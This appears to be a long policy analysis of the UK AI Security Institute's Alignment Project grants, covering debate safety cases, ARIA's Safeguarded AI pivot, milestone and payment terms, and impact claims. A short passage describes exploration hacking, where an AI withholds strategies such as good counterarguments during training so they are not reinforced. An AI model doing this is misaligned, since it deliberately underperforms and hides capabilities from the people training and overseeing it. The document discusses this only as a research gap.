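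A good Sponsor would also stop her from claiming too much. In prover-estimator debate, an unstable question gets no answer, so, as Buhl and colleagues point out, the method may need stability to be useful but not to be safe. Someone new to the field could easily miss that her theorem would let the agent answer more questions without necessarily making any of its answers more honest.

The theorem's value also depends on the other three claims. Suppose all four claims are independent, each of the other three has a 50% chance of holding, and the theorem raises the chance of claim 2 from 40% to 80%. The chance that the whole argument holds then rises from 5% to 10%. The argument still has a 90% chance of failing, mostly because of problems that a complexity theorist can't solve. AISI can fund other people to work on those, so it makes sense for her to be responsible for the theorem and for AISI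 to be responsible for the rest of the argument.

### Doubts about the model

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong alignment argument from their sketch. The most serious gap is in claim 1. An AI system might deliberately avoid certain strategies during training so that the training doesn't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Unless someone finds a way to rule this out, even a perfect proof of claim 2 won't complete the safety case.

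The proof might still be useful elsewhere. One commenter on the research agenda didn't expect debate to work but thought many of its subproblems were worth solving anyway. Someone replying on the team's behalf agreed that it was important for some of the ideas not to depend on debate.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. They say alignment safety cases concentrate on whether to release a finished model. They warn that this could lead to "paper safety", where writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They add that the main reason for using safety cases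 in AI is their record in other industries, which is irrelevant if the methods behind it don't carry over.

If they are right, a theorem could fill a gap in a safety case without making any system safer. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, because its central evidence is about how the company trains the agent, but a developer would still have to choose this kind of training. Buhl and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future systems, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. However, none of these commitments requires a company to use debate.

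The objections matter less if the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the sketches only to plan research, because a sketch that is a poor reason to trust an AI system can still be a good guide to what researchers should study next. AISI said that its 2024 work aimed to map uncertainties and open problems, and that nobody should expect high confidence from the sketches.

### ARIA writes the theory first

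The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder in the Alignment Project's coalition, gives its staff a much larger role in the theory of change. An ARIA programme director publishes a thesis explaining what new capability the programme should create and why it would matter. The director then divides the work into technical areas and funds teams to work on them.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. Its original thesis was that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees of safety. A successful demonstration would help build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies that the AI's actions are safe.

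The mathematicians in the programme were a long way from that goal. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams were to define formal languages for describing the world, stating what counts as safe, and recording proofs that an AI controller meets the requirements. Together they were to produce one definition, about as long as a dissertation, for other teams to build on. Fabio Zanasi at University College London worked on the theory of string diagrams, a way of doing mathematics with pictures, for processes that involve chance. For this to make AI safer, other teams had to build working tools, the demonstrations had to succeed, and governments or companies had to adopt gatekeepers. Dalrymple's thesis already made that argument, so a team like Zanasi's could concentrate on showing it could do the mathematics.

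ARIA also considers additionality, looking for programmes that are unlikely to succeed without its involvement. The Challenge Fund instead asked for individual projects that would not otherwise happen.

The disadvantage is that applicants also inherit the thesis's mistakes. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled the selection of a team to develop the programme's machine learning, shortly before applications closed. General-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, and he thought it would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already concluded he would probably choose nobody. Any team that had nearly finished its application lost its chance for reasons unrelated to the quality of its plan.

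In 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run ARIA's programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as its director, and he became an adviser. That May she published a new thesis that reuses one of the old numbers for a different area.

| | Original thesis, 2024 | New thesis, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Area 1 | mathematical tools | a wider set of tools, with £18 million moved from machine learning |
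| Technical Area 2 | machine learning | applications, starting with cybersecurity |
| Technical Area 3 | applications | no longer exists under this number |
| Intended route to safety | agreement that powerful AI needs a gatekeeper | a society more resilient to AI, with software and infrastructure that people can prove secure |

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann attributes the new direction to the speed of AI progress and the reduced likelihood of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for AI that helps run physical systems and operations. The start-up HASH, for example, had led a team that interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers to find uses for Safeguarded AI in their field. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, existing application projects could finish, and a few might receive extensions.

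The new applications call had one track for building and verifying secure components and another for attacking them. The call was due to close on 1 July 2026, but by September ARIA was accepting applications for the first track on a rolling basis. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA told the teams working on tools that their contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. But the reason for their work had changed. A definition once intended to help control powerful AI was now supposed to help AI agents produce secure software. A project's impact claim can evidently change a great deal while the researchers keep doing the same mathematics.

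Applicants to the Alignment Project choose their own problems, so they depend less on the funder's theory. But a team that rewrites its plan around debate takes on some of the same risk, because AISI's interests also change. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that AISI set up a safety case team soon after he arrived and later split it into several teams. Safety cases took up about 80% of his technical advisory work at first, but by the end most of that work was spread across AISI's other research.

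### Better plans or more similar ones

The revision probably improved many proposals. AISI had invited people who knew little about alignment, and an economist can't be expected to know which assumptions about AI training have already failed. An alignment specialist can point them out in an hour. Applicants also had more room to explain themselves than on the first form, and someone to tell them when a promised impact didn't follow from the research.

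The Sponsors' help may also have made the proposals more like AISI's own research. Applicants seeking up to £1 million have little reason to reject a Sponsor's suggestion, even when they are free to. UK AISI acknowledged that many of the questions it listed for applicants were about debate and the wider problem of overseeing AI whose work people can't easily check. Irving helped invent debate and co-wrote the safety case sketch. Applicants could see what interested the team without any pressure from a Sponsor.

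Some similarity among projects is useful. The four claims in the debate sketch are worth far more together than separately, and somebody has to make sure that researchers work on all of them. But similar projects may all fail for the same reason. Suppose AISI funds 60 projects that are useful only if debate works, and debate has a 20% chance of working. Then there is an 80% chance that all 60 are useless. If AISI instead divides them equally among five independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that all 60 are useless falls to about 33%. The expected number of useful projects is 12 in both cases.

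Irving favours a variety of approaches. He writes that AISI has no single alignment bet "that is all that likely to work", and that safety research inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. Grantees who all take advice from one team could end up with a similarly narrow range.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) did take steps against this. It told applicants that it had described some areas in more detail because its staff and collaborators had worked on them, not because they were more important. It also referred applicants to lists of problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The announcement featured three projects, on LawZero's AI system, the economics of AI control and the Stanford optimiser, and AISI's summaries of them don't mention debate or safety cases. This is only weak evidence of variety, because AISI chose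 those three to show the range of its portfolio.

The proposals would be much better evidence, but no shortlisted team appears to have published its drafts from before and after revision. If only the paragraph about impact had changed, the Sponsor would mostly have improved the wording. A new experiment or a named user would show that the research plan had changed too, and a smaller promise would suggest that the Sponsor had corrected an exaggeration. If many teams had independently added the same ideas from AISI's agenda, that would suggest conformity. The full application form asked for more detail than the first one, so some changes would have happened without a Sponsor. The Sponsors' written comments would help identify the changes they prompted. Applicants submitted both versions through the same government portal, so AISI could compare them for all 101 teams and check whether the plans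 that moved closest to its agenda were more likely to win.

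## Milestones, deliverables and payment in arrears

The funding agreement for an Alignment Project grant is based on the plan that the winning team revised with its Research Sponsor. The team then receives its money by reporting progress against that plan. A bold promise that helped in the competition can become awkward a few months later, when the AI Security Institute (AISI) checks whether the team has kept it.

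### What grantees agree to

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays monthly in arrears. The grantee spends its own money, reports on the month's work and is then reimbursed. In exceptional circumstances, AISI may make one payment in advance, decided case by case. When one applicant asked whether payments for a long project could be tied to milestones instead, AISI repeated the monthly terms. AISI says the Challenge Fund pays the same way.

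It is unclear how much payment depends on meeting milestones. AISI's guidance makes each payment "subject to submission of milestone-based reporting", so a team that reports missing a milestone has still met the condition. But AISI told applicants in one answer that payment is "based on milestones", which could mean that missing a milestone delays payment.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts research papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes as deliverables. These are all outputs, which a team can produce whether or not anyone uses them. Reporting typically includes a monthly call with the Sponsor and agreed financial and non-financial measures. AISI asks for less reporting from small, short projects than from large, long ones.

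At the end of the project, the team submits a report on its findings, deliverables and outcomes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews it to see "whether all agreed outcomes have been met". A team that can't finish must tell AISI as soon as possible. After a formal review, the funder may end the grant or ask for part of the money back "unless valid reasons are provided". AISI doesn't say what counts as a valid reason. A mathematician who discovers in month three that her theorem is false would presumably have one, but the terms are typically not negotiable, so when she signs she would have to trust that the funder would accept it.

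### Four months or twenty-four

AISI gave applicants inconsistent information about how long a project should last. It recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the fund in general. But AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, which covers the whole fund, describes projects as "expected to be for 4 to 6 months only". When a questioner at the applicants' webinar assumed four to 18 months, AISI answered without correcting the figure.

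The difference affected what applicants could ask for. The cost guidance rules out capital expenditure, such as equipment for long-term use, on the grounds that projects are short, and it limits software licences to the same four to six months. A team planning 18 months of experiments couldn't tell whether these limits applied. Perhaps AISI wrote the cost rules for its own short grants and didn't adapt them to the wider fund.

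The size of the awards suggests that many projects run for longer than six months. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, the average award of around £450,000 would employ nine people for six months or three people for 18 months. Most of these teams are more likely to have three people than nine, although some projects will have spent heavily on things other than staff.

On a six-month grant, the final report is due before most journals would have finished reviewing a paper. The team may also spend part of that time recruiting. AISI prefers projects to start within about two weeks of signing, though it lets applicants plan for a later start. Grantees must submit the final report together with any impact assessment that AISI requires. After six months, that assessment would usually be another forecast, informed by the project's results.

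### The government rules behind the terms

Most of these terms apply to government grants in general, not only to those for AI research. The UK's *Government Functional Standard GovS 015* (2021) sets rules for grants from every department. Under the standard, departments normally pay in arrears, on evidence of what the recipient has spent, and pay in advance only "by exception".

In *6: Grant Agreements*, guidance last updated in September 2026, the UK Cabinet Office expects departments to "avoid paying portions of funding up-front, except where that can be fully justified", and to get formal approval for any exception. It also recommends releasing regular payments only after the recipient has sent in satisfactory reports on its spending and its work, presumably because money is difficult to recover once an organisation has spent it.

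The Scottish Government's *Scottish Public Finance Manual* has a similar rule for its own grants, which "should not be paid in advance of need". This is easier on small organisations than payment in arrears. A charity that pays salaries on the 28th needs the money that day, so a grant arriving that morning would not be in advance of need. The Cabinet Office also says that payment should reflect need, which gives departments some room to pay before costs fall due.

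Under the UK government's standard, a grant agreement should include "required milestones" and "intended outcomes". The standard's glossary defines an output as a product that the project hands over to users, and an outcome as a result of change, "normally affecting real-world behaviour or circumstances". The Cabinet Office guidance calls for "agreed indicative delivery KPIs or milestones and longer-term outcomes". KPIs, or key performance indicators, are the measures a funder uses to track progress.

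AISI probably uses "outcomes" in a looser sense than this. Its assessment criteria listed "expected outcomes" next to objectives and methods, where the phrase seems to mean research results. If AISI does mean the stricter sense, its check on the final report could be severe, because a team that wrote "AI companies will use our method" would have agreed to an outcome that depends on other people's decisions. A careful team would ask which meaning applies before signing.

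The standard makes an exception for research whose outcomes nobody can foresee. The agreement can then describe why the researchers are doing the work, what they will do and what they are aiming for. The UK Cabinet Office's *8: Performance and Monitoring* extends this exception to performance measures that "genuinely cannot be specified". The funder must still be able to stop paying if the work doesn't match expectations.

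AISI could therefore have funded a theorist on a clear statement of purpose, without dated targets, but it asked everyone for milestones. Departments must follow the Cabinet Office's guidance or record a reason for departing from it, so an official who drops the milestones has to justify the decision.

Tax law gives officials a reason not to define a recipient's obligations too precisely. Grants are normally outside value added tax because the government receives nothing in exchange for the money. The UK government warns departments that a grant with overly specific obligations may be treated as a purchase and become taxable.

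### Terms from a template

Many departments start from the UK government's *Model Grant Funding Agreement (MGFA)* (2025), a template with blanks for each programme to fill in. The government published it for transparency and says departments don't have to use it and can change its terms. An AISI grantee's terms are likely to be based on this template, but it doesn't show what any grantee signed.

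AISI draws on the same material. Its list of ineligible costs repeats much of the government's list almost word for word, including items that are uncommon in a learning theory project, such as bad debts to related parties and compensation for unfair dismissal. The UK Space Agency's *IBF Call 3 Grant Funding Agreement Template* also follows the model's order of clauses.

Several clauses in the UK government's model would turn an applicant's claims into commitments:

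- The department makes the grant on the basis of the application and attaches a copy to the agreement.
- The recipient reports on progress towards agreed outcomes, milestones and performance measures, with numbers where possible.
- The recipient may not change the funded activities, but the department may do so after giving notice.
- Once a year the department reviews the grant. It can then revise the milestones, change the funding, ask for a plan to improve delivery, or end the grant.

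The UK government's *9: Annual Review and Reconciliation* lists similar results of a review, including termination when performance is consistently below the agreed tolerance.

The ban on changes suits research poorly, because a team that learns something in month two will often want to do something different in month three. Under the template, the parties usually revise milestones at the annual review, but a six-month project ends before then. The team and AISI can presumably agree on changes during their monthly calls, and the Cabinet Office's guidance does allow an agreement to be amended. But the guidance also warns that departments are likely to need legal advice to do this, and a six-month project could be well advanced before the lawyers agree on the wording.

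### The cash a small charity must find

The effect of payment in arrears depends on how quickly the funder pays. The model agreement gives the department 30 days to pay after it approves a claim. The Centre for Earth Observation Instrumentation uses a similar agreement for its grants and asks for claims by the fifth working day of the following month (CEOI, 2024). On that timetable, a salary paid in mid-September may not be reimbursed until early November.

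Suppose a small charity wins a £300,000 grant for a six-month project that costs £50,000 a month, mostly in salaries. The funder should reimburse each month's costs at the end of the following month. The table shows how much the charity has spent but not yet recovered on each date, just before any payment due that day.

| End of month | Spent so far | Cash needed if payments are on time | Cash needed if every payment is a month late |
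|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| 2 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| 3 | £150,000 | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| 4 | £200,000 | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| 5 | £250,000 | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| 6 | £300,000 | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| 7 | £300,000 | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| 8 | £300,000 | £0 | £50,000 |

If the funder pays a month late, the charity has to cover £150,000 itself, or half the grant. With £100,000 in reserve, it can just manage when payments arrive on time, but a late payment leaves it unable to pay salaries for month three, even if the research is going well.

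At 8% interest a year, borrowing the money would cost the charity about £3,000 if the payments were on time and £5,000 if they were late. Finding a lender would be harder than paying the interest, because the charity's only security is a promise of repayment. AISI doesn't pay contingency costs, so the charity can't budget for a delay. Under the model agreement, the department accepts no liability for losses caused by late payment, but it may refuse to pay a claim that the recipient submits late.

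How much an advance would help depends on when the funder recovers it. If AISI paid the first £50,000 at the start and deducted it from the first claim, the charity would still need £150,000 by the end of month four, only a month later than without the advance. To reduce the peak to £100,000, AISI would have to deduct the advance from the last claim instead. An applicant who negotiates an advance should therefore ask when the funder will recover it.

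Foreign grantees also bear exchange-rate risk. AISI sets the grant in pounds, using the exchange rate on the day of the application. If the pound then falls by 5% against the currency in which a charity pays its staff, a £300,000 grant loses £15,000 of its value, and the charity has to make up the difference.

A large university can easily cover these sums until the grant is paid. Independent researchers may also avoid the problem, because the AI Security Institute usually pairs them with a host organisation that receives the money and could cover the gap. New non-profits that employ their own staff have the most difficulty with the payment terms, and some will not apply because of them. Those that do apply have a strong reason to choose milestones they are certain to reach, since a dispute over one report could leave them unable to pay salaries.

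### A proof that may not exist

Theorists find it hard to write milestones they are certain to reach. The complexity theorist from the earlier example wants to prove that any unstable argument, one whose conclusion changes when its probabilities shift slightly, can be turned into a stable one (theorem X). The one important line in her first plan is "Prove X by month 5."

Suppose there is a 60% chance that X is true. If it is, she has a 50% chance of proving it in five months, and if it isn't, she has a 50% chance of finding a counterexample in that time. She then has a 30% chance of proving X, a 20% chance of disproving it, and a 50% chance of having no answer. If her milestone is a proof of X, she will probably miss it, however hard she works.

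Changing it to "prove or disprove X" raises her chance of success only to 50%, because the problem may simply take longer than five months. To be safe, she needs milestones that she can reach even if she never finds out whether X is true:

| Month | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1 | A precise statement of X, with its assumptions and a worked example |
| 2 | A note on the simplest special case, with a proof, a counterexample or an account of where each attempt failed |
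| 3 | A decision, made with AISI, to pursue X, try a weaker version or search for a counterexample |
| 5 | A draft paper with the strongest result so far and the approaches that failed |
| 6 | The final paper, and a note on what it means for the safety case for debate |

The two plans involve the same mathematics but support different claims. With "prove X", she can write that her project will show when people can trust the results of a debate between AI systems, and that developers will be able to use debate more safely. This impact depends on X being true and on her proving it. With the second plan, she promises outputs (a statement, some notes and a paper) and one modest outcome, that AISI will be better able to decide whether to fund more work on the problem.

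The second plan is better in most respects. Under the first, a counterexample counts as a failure, even though it might save AISI from paying several other teams to attempt the same proof. The first plan also gives her an incentive to pick a theorem she has nearly proved already, or to add assumptions until X becomes easy. The second removes most of that incentive.

Its weakness is that an unproductive team could reach every milestone too. Anyone can write a note about failed attempts, so AISI would need a Sponsor who understands the mathematics to judge whether the attempts were any good. The theorist also still needed an impact claim to win the grant. She can describe a large benefit in her problem statement and promise only a paper under deliverables. If other applicants reason as she does, the competition will encourage large claims about impact while the payment terms encourage small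 promises about outputs.

### What studies of other research funding found

No study appears to have tested these terms on alignment researchers. The best-known evidence on the general question comes from American biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, supports people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time, and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, pays for defined projects, reviews them sooner and is less forgiving at renewal.

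The economists studied 73 scientists appointed by Howard Hughes and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the Howard Hughes group, then compared how each group's work changed over time. They estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment increased a scientist's total publications by 39%, and publications among the most cited 1% by 96%. The appointed scientists also produced 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect more papers at both extremes from people who had started taking bigger risks.

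The result supports the view that short projects with fixed promises discourage ambitious research, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from milestones. Howard Hughes also provides generous funding and prestige, and its selectors may have spotted promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. Even the less flexible NIH grants in the comparison ran for years, whereas some Alignment Project grants last six months. The scientists were already leading researchers with their own laboratories, unlike a mathematician trying alignment for the first time. Highly cited papers are also only a rough guide to whether research makes AI safer.

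A laboratory experiment isolates the payment terms better. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso had participants run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. People whose pay depended only on the last ten rounds explored more and found better strategies than people whose pay depended on every round. The threat of ending the experiment early after poor results reduced exploration, and a guaranteed payment on termination partly offset this. A grant that AISI can end after a few bad reports creates a similar threat. But a researcher on a fixed salary doesn't earn less after each failed proof, and the experiment's task is much simpler than choosing a research problem.

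More recent evidence suggests that the length of a grant matters less than critics of short grants assume. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered American academics hypothetical grants whose size and length varied randomly, and asked how each would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not researchers without tenure. The effects were small, and the academics were very reluctant to give up money for more time. Myers and Tham concluded that the design of a grant probably matters more for who applies than for how winners do their research.

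These answers concerned hypothetical grants, and respondents may not know how they would behave with real ones. If the finding holds for alignment research, giving a postdoctoral researcher 24 months instead of six might do little to make her take more risks in her research while her job remains insecure. The finding also makes milestones look less important than payment in arrears, which affects who can apply.

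ARPA-E, an American government agency that funds risky energy technology, uses milestones flexibly. Its programme directors follow each project closely. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) draws on the agency's internal records to describe how the directors rewrote or removed milestones as projects developed, and how they ended some projects early. A milestone at ARPA-E is a reason for the director and the team to reconsider the plan, much like month three in the theorist's second version.

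The study describes how ARPA-E manages risk, but it has no comparison group of similar projects with fixed milestones, so it can't show that flexible milestones produced better technology. Energy projects also have natural measurements, such as how much energy a battery stores, so a director can see how far a project falls short of its target. Progress on a proof is harder to measure, because a theorist who seems 80% of the way there may be one day from finishing or may have an argument that can never work. AISI's Sponsors know the subject and talk to grantees every month, so they could play a role like that of ARPA-E's directors, but only if the agreement lets them change a milestone without a long legal process.

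### Why a funder would still want milestones

Under the government's standard, a senior official answers to Parliament for how each department uses its resources. That official can rarely show that a grant made AI safer, but a paper or working code at least shows that the team did what it was paid to do. Without milestones, the official would have to rely on the researchers' reputations, which would favour those who are already well known.

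Milestones also let a funder stop bad projects early. Suppose AISI funds 60 projects like the £300,000 one above, of which 42 are sound and 18 have no real prospect of success. After a review at two months, AISI stops 12 of the hopeless projects and, by mistake, three of the sound ones. Each stop saves £200,000, for a total of £3 million, which is enough to fund ten new projects. If the new projects are as good as the old ones, seven of them will be sound, which more than replaces the three stopped by mistake.

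On these numbers, the review does more good than harm as long as the reviewers mistakenly stop no more than ten of the 42 sound projects. The calculation leaves out the staff who lose their jobs and the researchers who choose safer problems because they fear the review. It also assumes that two months is long enough to recognise a hopeless project, which is plausible for an experiment that needs data the team can't get, but much less plausible for a proof.

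Newcomers may benefit the most from milestones. The AI Security Institute told applicants that they were less likely to be approved without evidence of successful research. A funder that can stop paying after two months risks far less on an unknown team than one that commits the whole grant, so milestones make such teams easier to fund. A dated plan can also help people who have never run a research project, especially if a specialist reviews it with them each month.

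Payment in arrears works against this benefit, because an unknown team is also the least likely to have £150,000 in the bank. AISI's single advance payment covers only the first stage, so a charity without reserves would run short in the second. AISI could keep the milestones but pay the charity £100,000 at the start of each two-month stage, once it had accepted the report on the previous one. The charity would never have to lend the project money, and AISI could still stop after any stage with at most £100,000 at risk. The UK government's model agreement has an optional clause that would allow this, under which a department pays once it has enough assurance that the recipient will spend the grant properly.

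## Policy relevance and the promise of public benefit

Milestones help a department show that a grantee did the work, but not that the work was worth paying for. Officials have to make that case before they spend anything.

### The department's own case

British departments must follow *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraisal, when they propose significant public spending. Appraisal means weighing a proposal's costs, benefits and risks before anyone approves it. Officials set out the result in a business case, using the steps in HM Treasury's *Guidance on developing business cases* (2024). The current edition of the Green Book dates from February 2026, so AISI designed its three grant programmes under an earlier one.

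A business case starts with five elements. The right-hand column below is an invented example of how an official might fill them in for alignment grants.

| Element | What officials have to explain | Possible answer for alignment grants |
|---|---|---|
| Case for change | why the government should act, and why businesses, households and charities can't do it alone | companies spend too little on safety research that their rivals could also use |
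| Theory of change | how the spending leads to the intended outcomes | grants attract new researchers, who solve open problems, and developers use the solutions |
| Business as usual | what would happen without the proposal | companies and charities would fund some of the research anyway |
| Objectives | specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited aims | a set number of open problems solved by a set date |
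| Strategic fit | how the proposal serves the government's wider aims | national security, or economic growth through AI |

The case for change is fairly easy to make, because a published theorem about overseeing AI is what economists call a public good. Nobody can be charged for using it, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Markets supply too little of such goods, and the Green Book gives national security and flood defences as examples.

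Business as usual is harder to establish because officials have to estimate what private funders would have done. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) The Alignment Project launched with about $20 million, more than Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest private funder, spent that year, so charities probably would not have paid for all the same work.

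Under the UK government's rules, only benefits to UK residents count. AISI can still fund a mathematician in another country, since UK residents gain from safer AI wherever the research is done. But an official can claim only the UK share of a worldwide benefit, which makes a domestic benefit, such as hospitals adopting AI sooner, relatively attractive to put in a business case.

The business case also needs a plan for monitoring and evaluation. The Magenta Book, which is separate guidance, covers how to write this plan and how to assess a programme once it is running. Evaluators take their questions from the theory of change. In the example above, they would ask whether new researchers arrived, whether those researchers solved the problems, and whether developers used the solutions. Officials are supposed to think about evaluation from the outset, and clear promises from applicants give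 them something to measure later.

When benefits have no obvious price, as is the case for many here, the Green Book allows officials to estimate the costs in pounds and describe the benefits in other terms. Officials can also calculate a switching value, which is how far one assumption would have to change before a proposal stopped being good value. For instance, if a disaster caused by misaligned AI would cost UK residents £100 billion, a £27 million programme would break even by reducing the chance of that disaster by 0.027 percentage points, or about one in 3,700. Ministers can then debate whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

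### How much of this reaches the applicant

The same calculation is useless for judging a single project. An average grant of about £450,000 would break even if it reduced the chance of the disaster by about one in 220,000, but no reviewer can tell whether a theorem reduces it by one in 100,000 or one in a million.

The UK government's Green Book has a sensible answer to this problem, using the example of a railway extension made up of stations, track and signals. Officials appraising the signals shouldn't count the benefits of the whole railway or try to work out the signals' share of them. The railway programme has already established the need for signals, so officials only have to decide which ones to buy.

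By the same reasoning, the department should make the case for alignment research as a whole, and a theorist should only have to show that the programme needs her theorem. Asking her how much safer it will make Britain is like asking a railway signalling engineer how much the economy of the town at the end of the line will grow. The analogy is imperfect because railways are known to need signals, but nobody knows which theorems, if any, safe AI needs.

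The Alignment Project's criteria mostly follow this reasoning. The AI Security Institute accepted "actionable insights for policymakers and practitioners" as one way to show relevance, but a mathematician could instead fill a gap in knowledge, and could write about the needs of industry rather than those of regulators.

Policy research on governance and international relations was also eligible if it fitted the AI Security Institute's priorities and met the same criteria. The institute told another questioner that outputs could be general or aimed at a sector such as health or defence, though it especially welcomed new technical methods with "concrete use cases".

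AISI took on some of the work of getting research to policymakers. When the AI Safety Institute announced the Systemic grants, it wanted proposals to lead to "meaningful impact" and offered to connect grantees with people inside and outside government who could use their ideas. In the Alignment Project, grantees own their intellectual property, but the AI Security Institute says the project receives a free, worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. AISI could therefore, for example, pass a monitoring tool to a regulator even if the researchers who built it had lost interest. When asked how it would make outputs accessible to the general public, AISI gave no specific measures.

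These arrangements make one kind of policy promise very easy to keep. A team that promises to "inform government thinking on AI risk" will probably have done so by the end of its first monthly call with AISI. The claim is true, but it barely helps a reviewer choose between applicants, because every other team could make it.

### Trust as a reason for funding alignment

Ministers have given the public a different account of the benefits. The UK government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It calls a lack of trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and claims that solving alignment would remove that barrier. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, linked the fund to growth, better public services and skilled jobs.

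Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, repeated the argument when the UK government announced the first awards in February 2026. "Trust is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption," he said, and alignment research "tackles this head-on". The press release mentions shorter medical scan times and new jobs among the benefits of AI that people trust. Neither release gives evidence that worries about alignment are what keeps people from using AI.

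The argument needs several things to be true:

- Researchers make AI systems more reliable in ways that matter to ordinary users.
- People notice the improvement and trust the systems more.
- Lack of trust, and not cost or usefulness, was what had stopped them using AI.
- Wider use makes people better off.

The second step is particularly weak for alignment. Much of the research is about how AI systems go wrong, and a study showing that a popular model deceives its users would presumably make people trust it less. That could be a good result, because people are better off distrusting an unreliable system, and a campaign that raised trust without improving the system would do harm. Also, a theorem about systems more capable than today's does not help a patient who is nervous about the software reading her scan this year.

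Others quoted in the launch announcement gave different reasons. AISI's Geoffrey Irving warned that highly capable misaligned systems could act in ways beyond human control. His argument would be just as strong if everyone already trusted AI completely, and perhaps stronger, because people would have handed over more decisions to it.

The AI Security Institute doesn't make the trust argument in its application guidance, cost guidance or published answers to applicants, or on the front page of the project's website. It comes closest on the front page, where it lists benefits AI could bring, including medical breakthroughs, sustainable energy and a solution to the global housing crisis, and says they depend on powerful AI systems acting as people intend. The ministers' argument depends instead on whether people believe that AI works properly.

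The published documents did not require applicants to mention adoption, growth or the British economy, though the full proposal template, which shortlisted applicants received through the funding portal, could have included a question about trust. The trust argument looks like what the Green Book calls strategic fit, a way for ministers to connect a specialised research fund to the government's main economic aims. Some applicants may have copied it from the press release anyway, thinking the funder wanted to hear it.

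### Informing policy without lobbying

A team that wants to affect policy can't use an AI Security Institute grant to pay for lobbying, whether by an outside firm or by its own staff. The institute defines lobbying as activities intended to influence Parliament, government or political activity, or attempts to influence "legislative or regulatory action".

Related rules bar grantees from spending the money on party political activities, entertaining aimed at exerting undue influence on government policy, or petitioning for more funding. Grantees also cannot use it to help one part of government challenge another on topics unrelated to the project's purpose. Without such rules, a department could pay outside groups to campaign for its own policies, or taxpayers could end up funding both sides of a political argument.

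The definition is broad enough to cause problems for research meant to help policymakers. Suppose a team finds that a common safety test misses half of the dangerous behaviour it should catch. Sending AISI the results is clearly fine, since the funding agreement requires a report, and campaigning for a law that requires a better test is clearly lobbying. But recommending a better test to a regulator is, on a literal reading, an attempt to influence regulatory action, even though it is also the kind of "actionable insight" that AISI asked for.

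AISI presumably doesn't mean to forbid that recommendation, and no sensible official would claw back a grant over it. But the cost guidance contains no explicit exception for answering a government consultation or giving evidence to a parliamentary committee, so a cautious applicant will write that the project will "inform" policy rather than change it.

This wording is also more accurate, because researchers don't decide what the law says, so careful applicants might choose it even without a rule against lobbying. But it hides a step in the theory of change. If the test makes people safer only once a regulator requires it, somebody has to persuade the regulator, and "inform" lets the applicant avoid saying who. The rule restricts how grantees spend the money, not what they may say, so a charity could pay for the persuasion from another source. It would then have good reason to mention that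 work in its proposal, as long as it kept the costs separate.

### Britain's earlier experiment with impact statements

UK research councils asked scientists in every field for something similar for a decade. They introduced "Pathways to Impact" in 2009 to encourage researchers to produce benefits outside universities, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. Applicants wrote a two-page attachment on how they would work with potential users of the research outside academia, and an Impact Summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how.

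Applicants were therefore asked mainly for commitments in the attachment and forecasts in the summary. Critics thought the distinction made little difference in practice, because asking how people will benefit is an indirect way of asking what the impact will be.

Applicants to the councils could, in principle, decline to promise anything. *Impact sensationalism* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) points out that, under the councils' policy, researchers who saw no route to impact should use the space to explain why. The councils expected this to be rare, and they insisted that scientific excellence came before impact. The Alignment Project's published guidance has no similar exception, and AISI told applicants that they had to pass every criterion, so its rule is stricter on paper.

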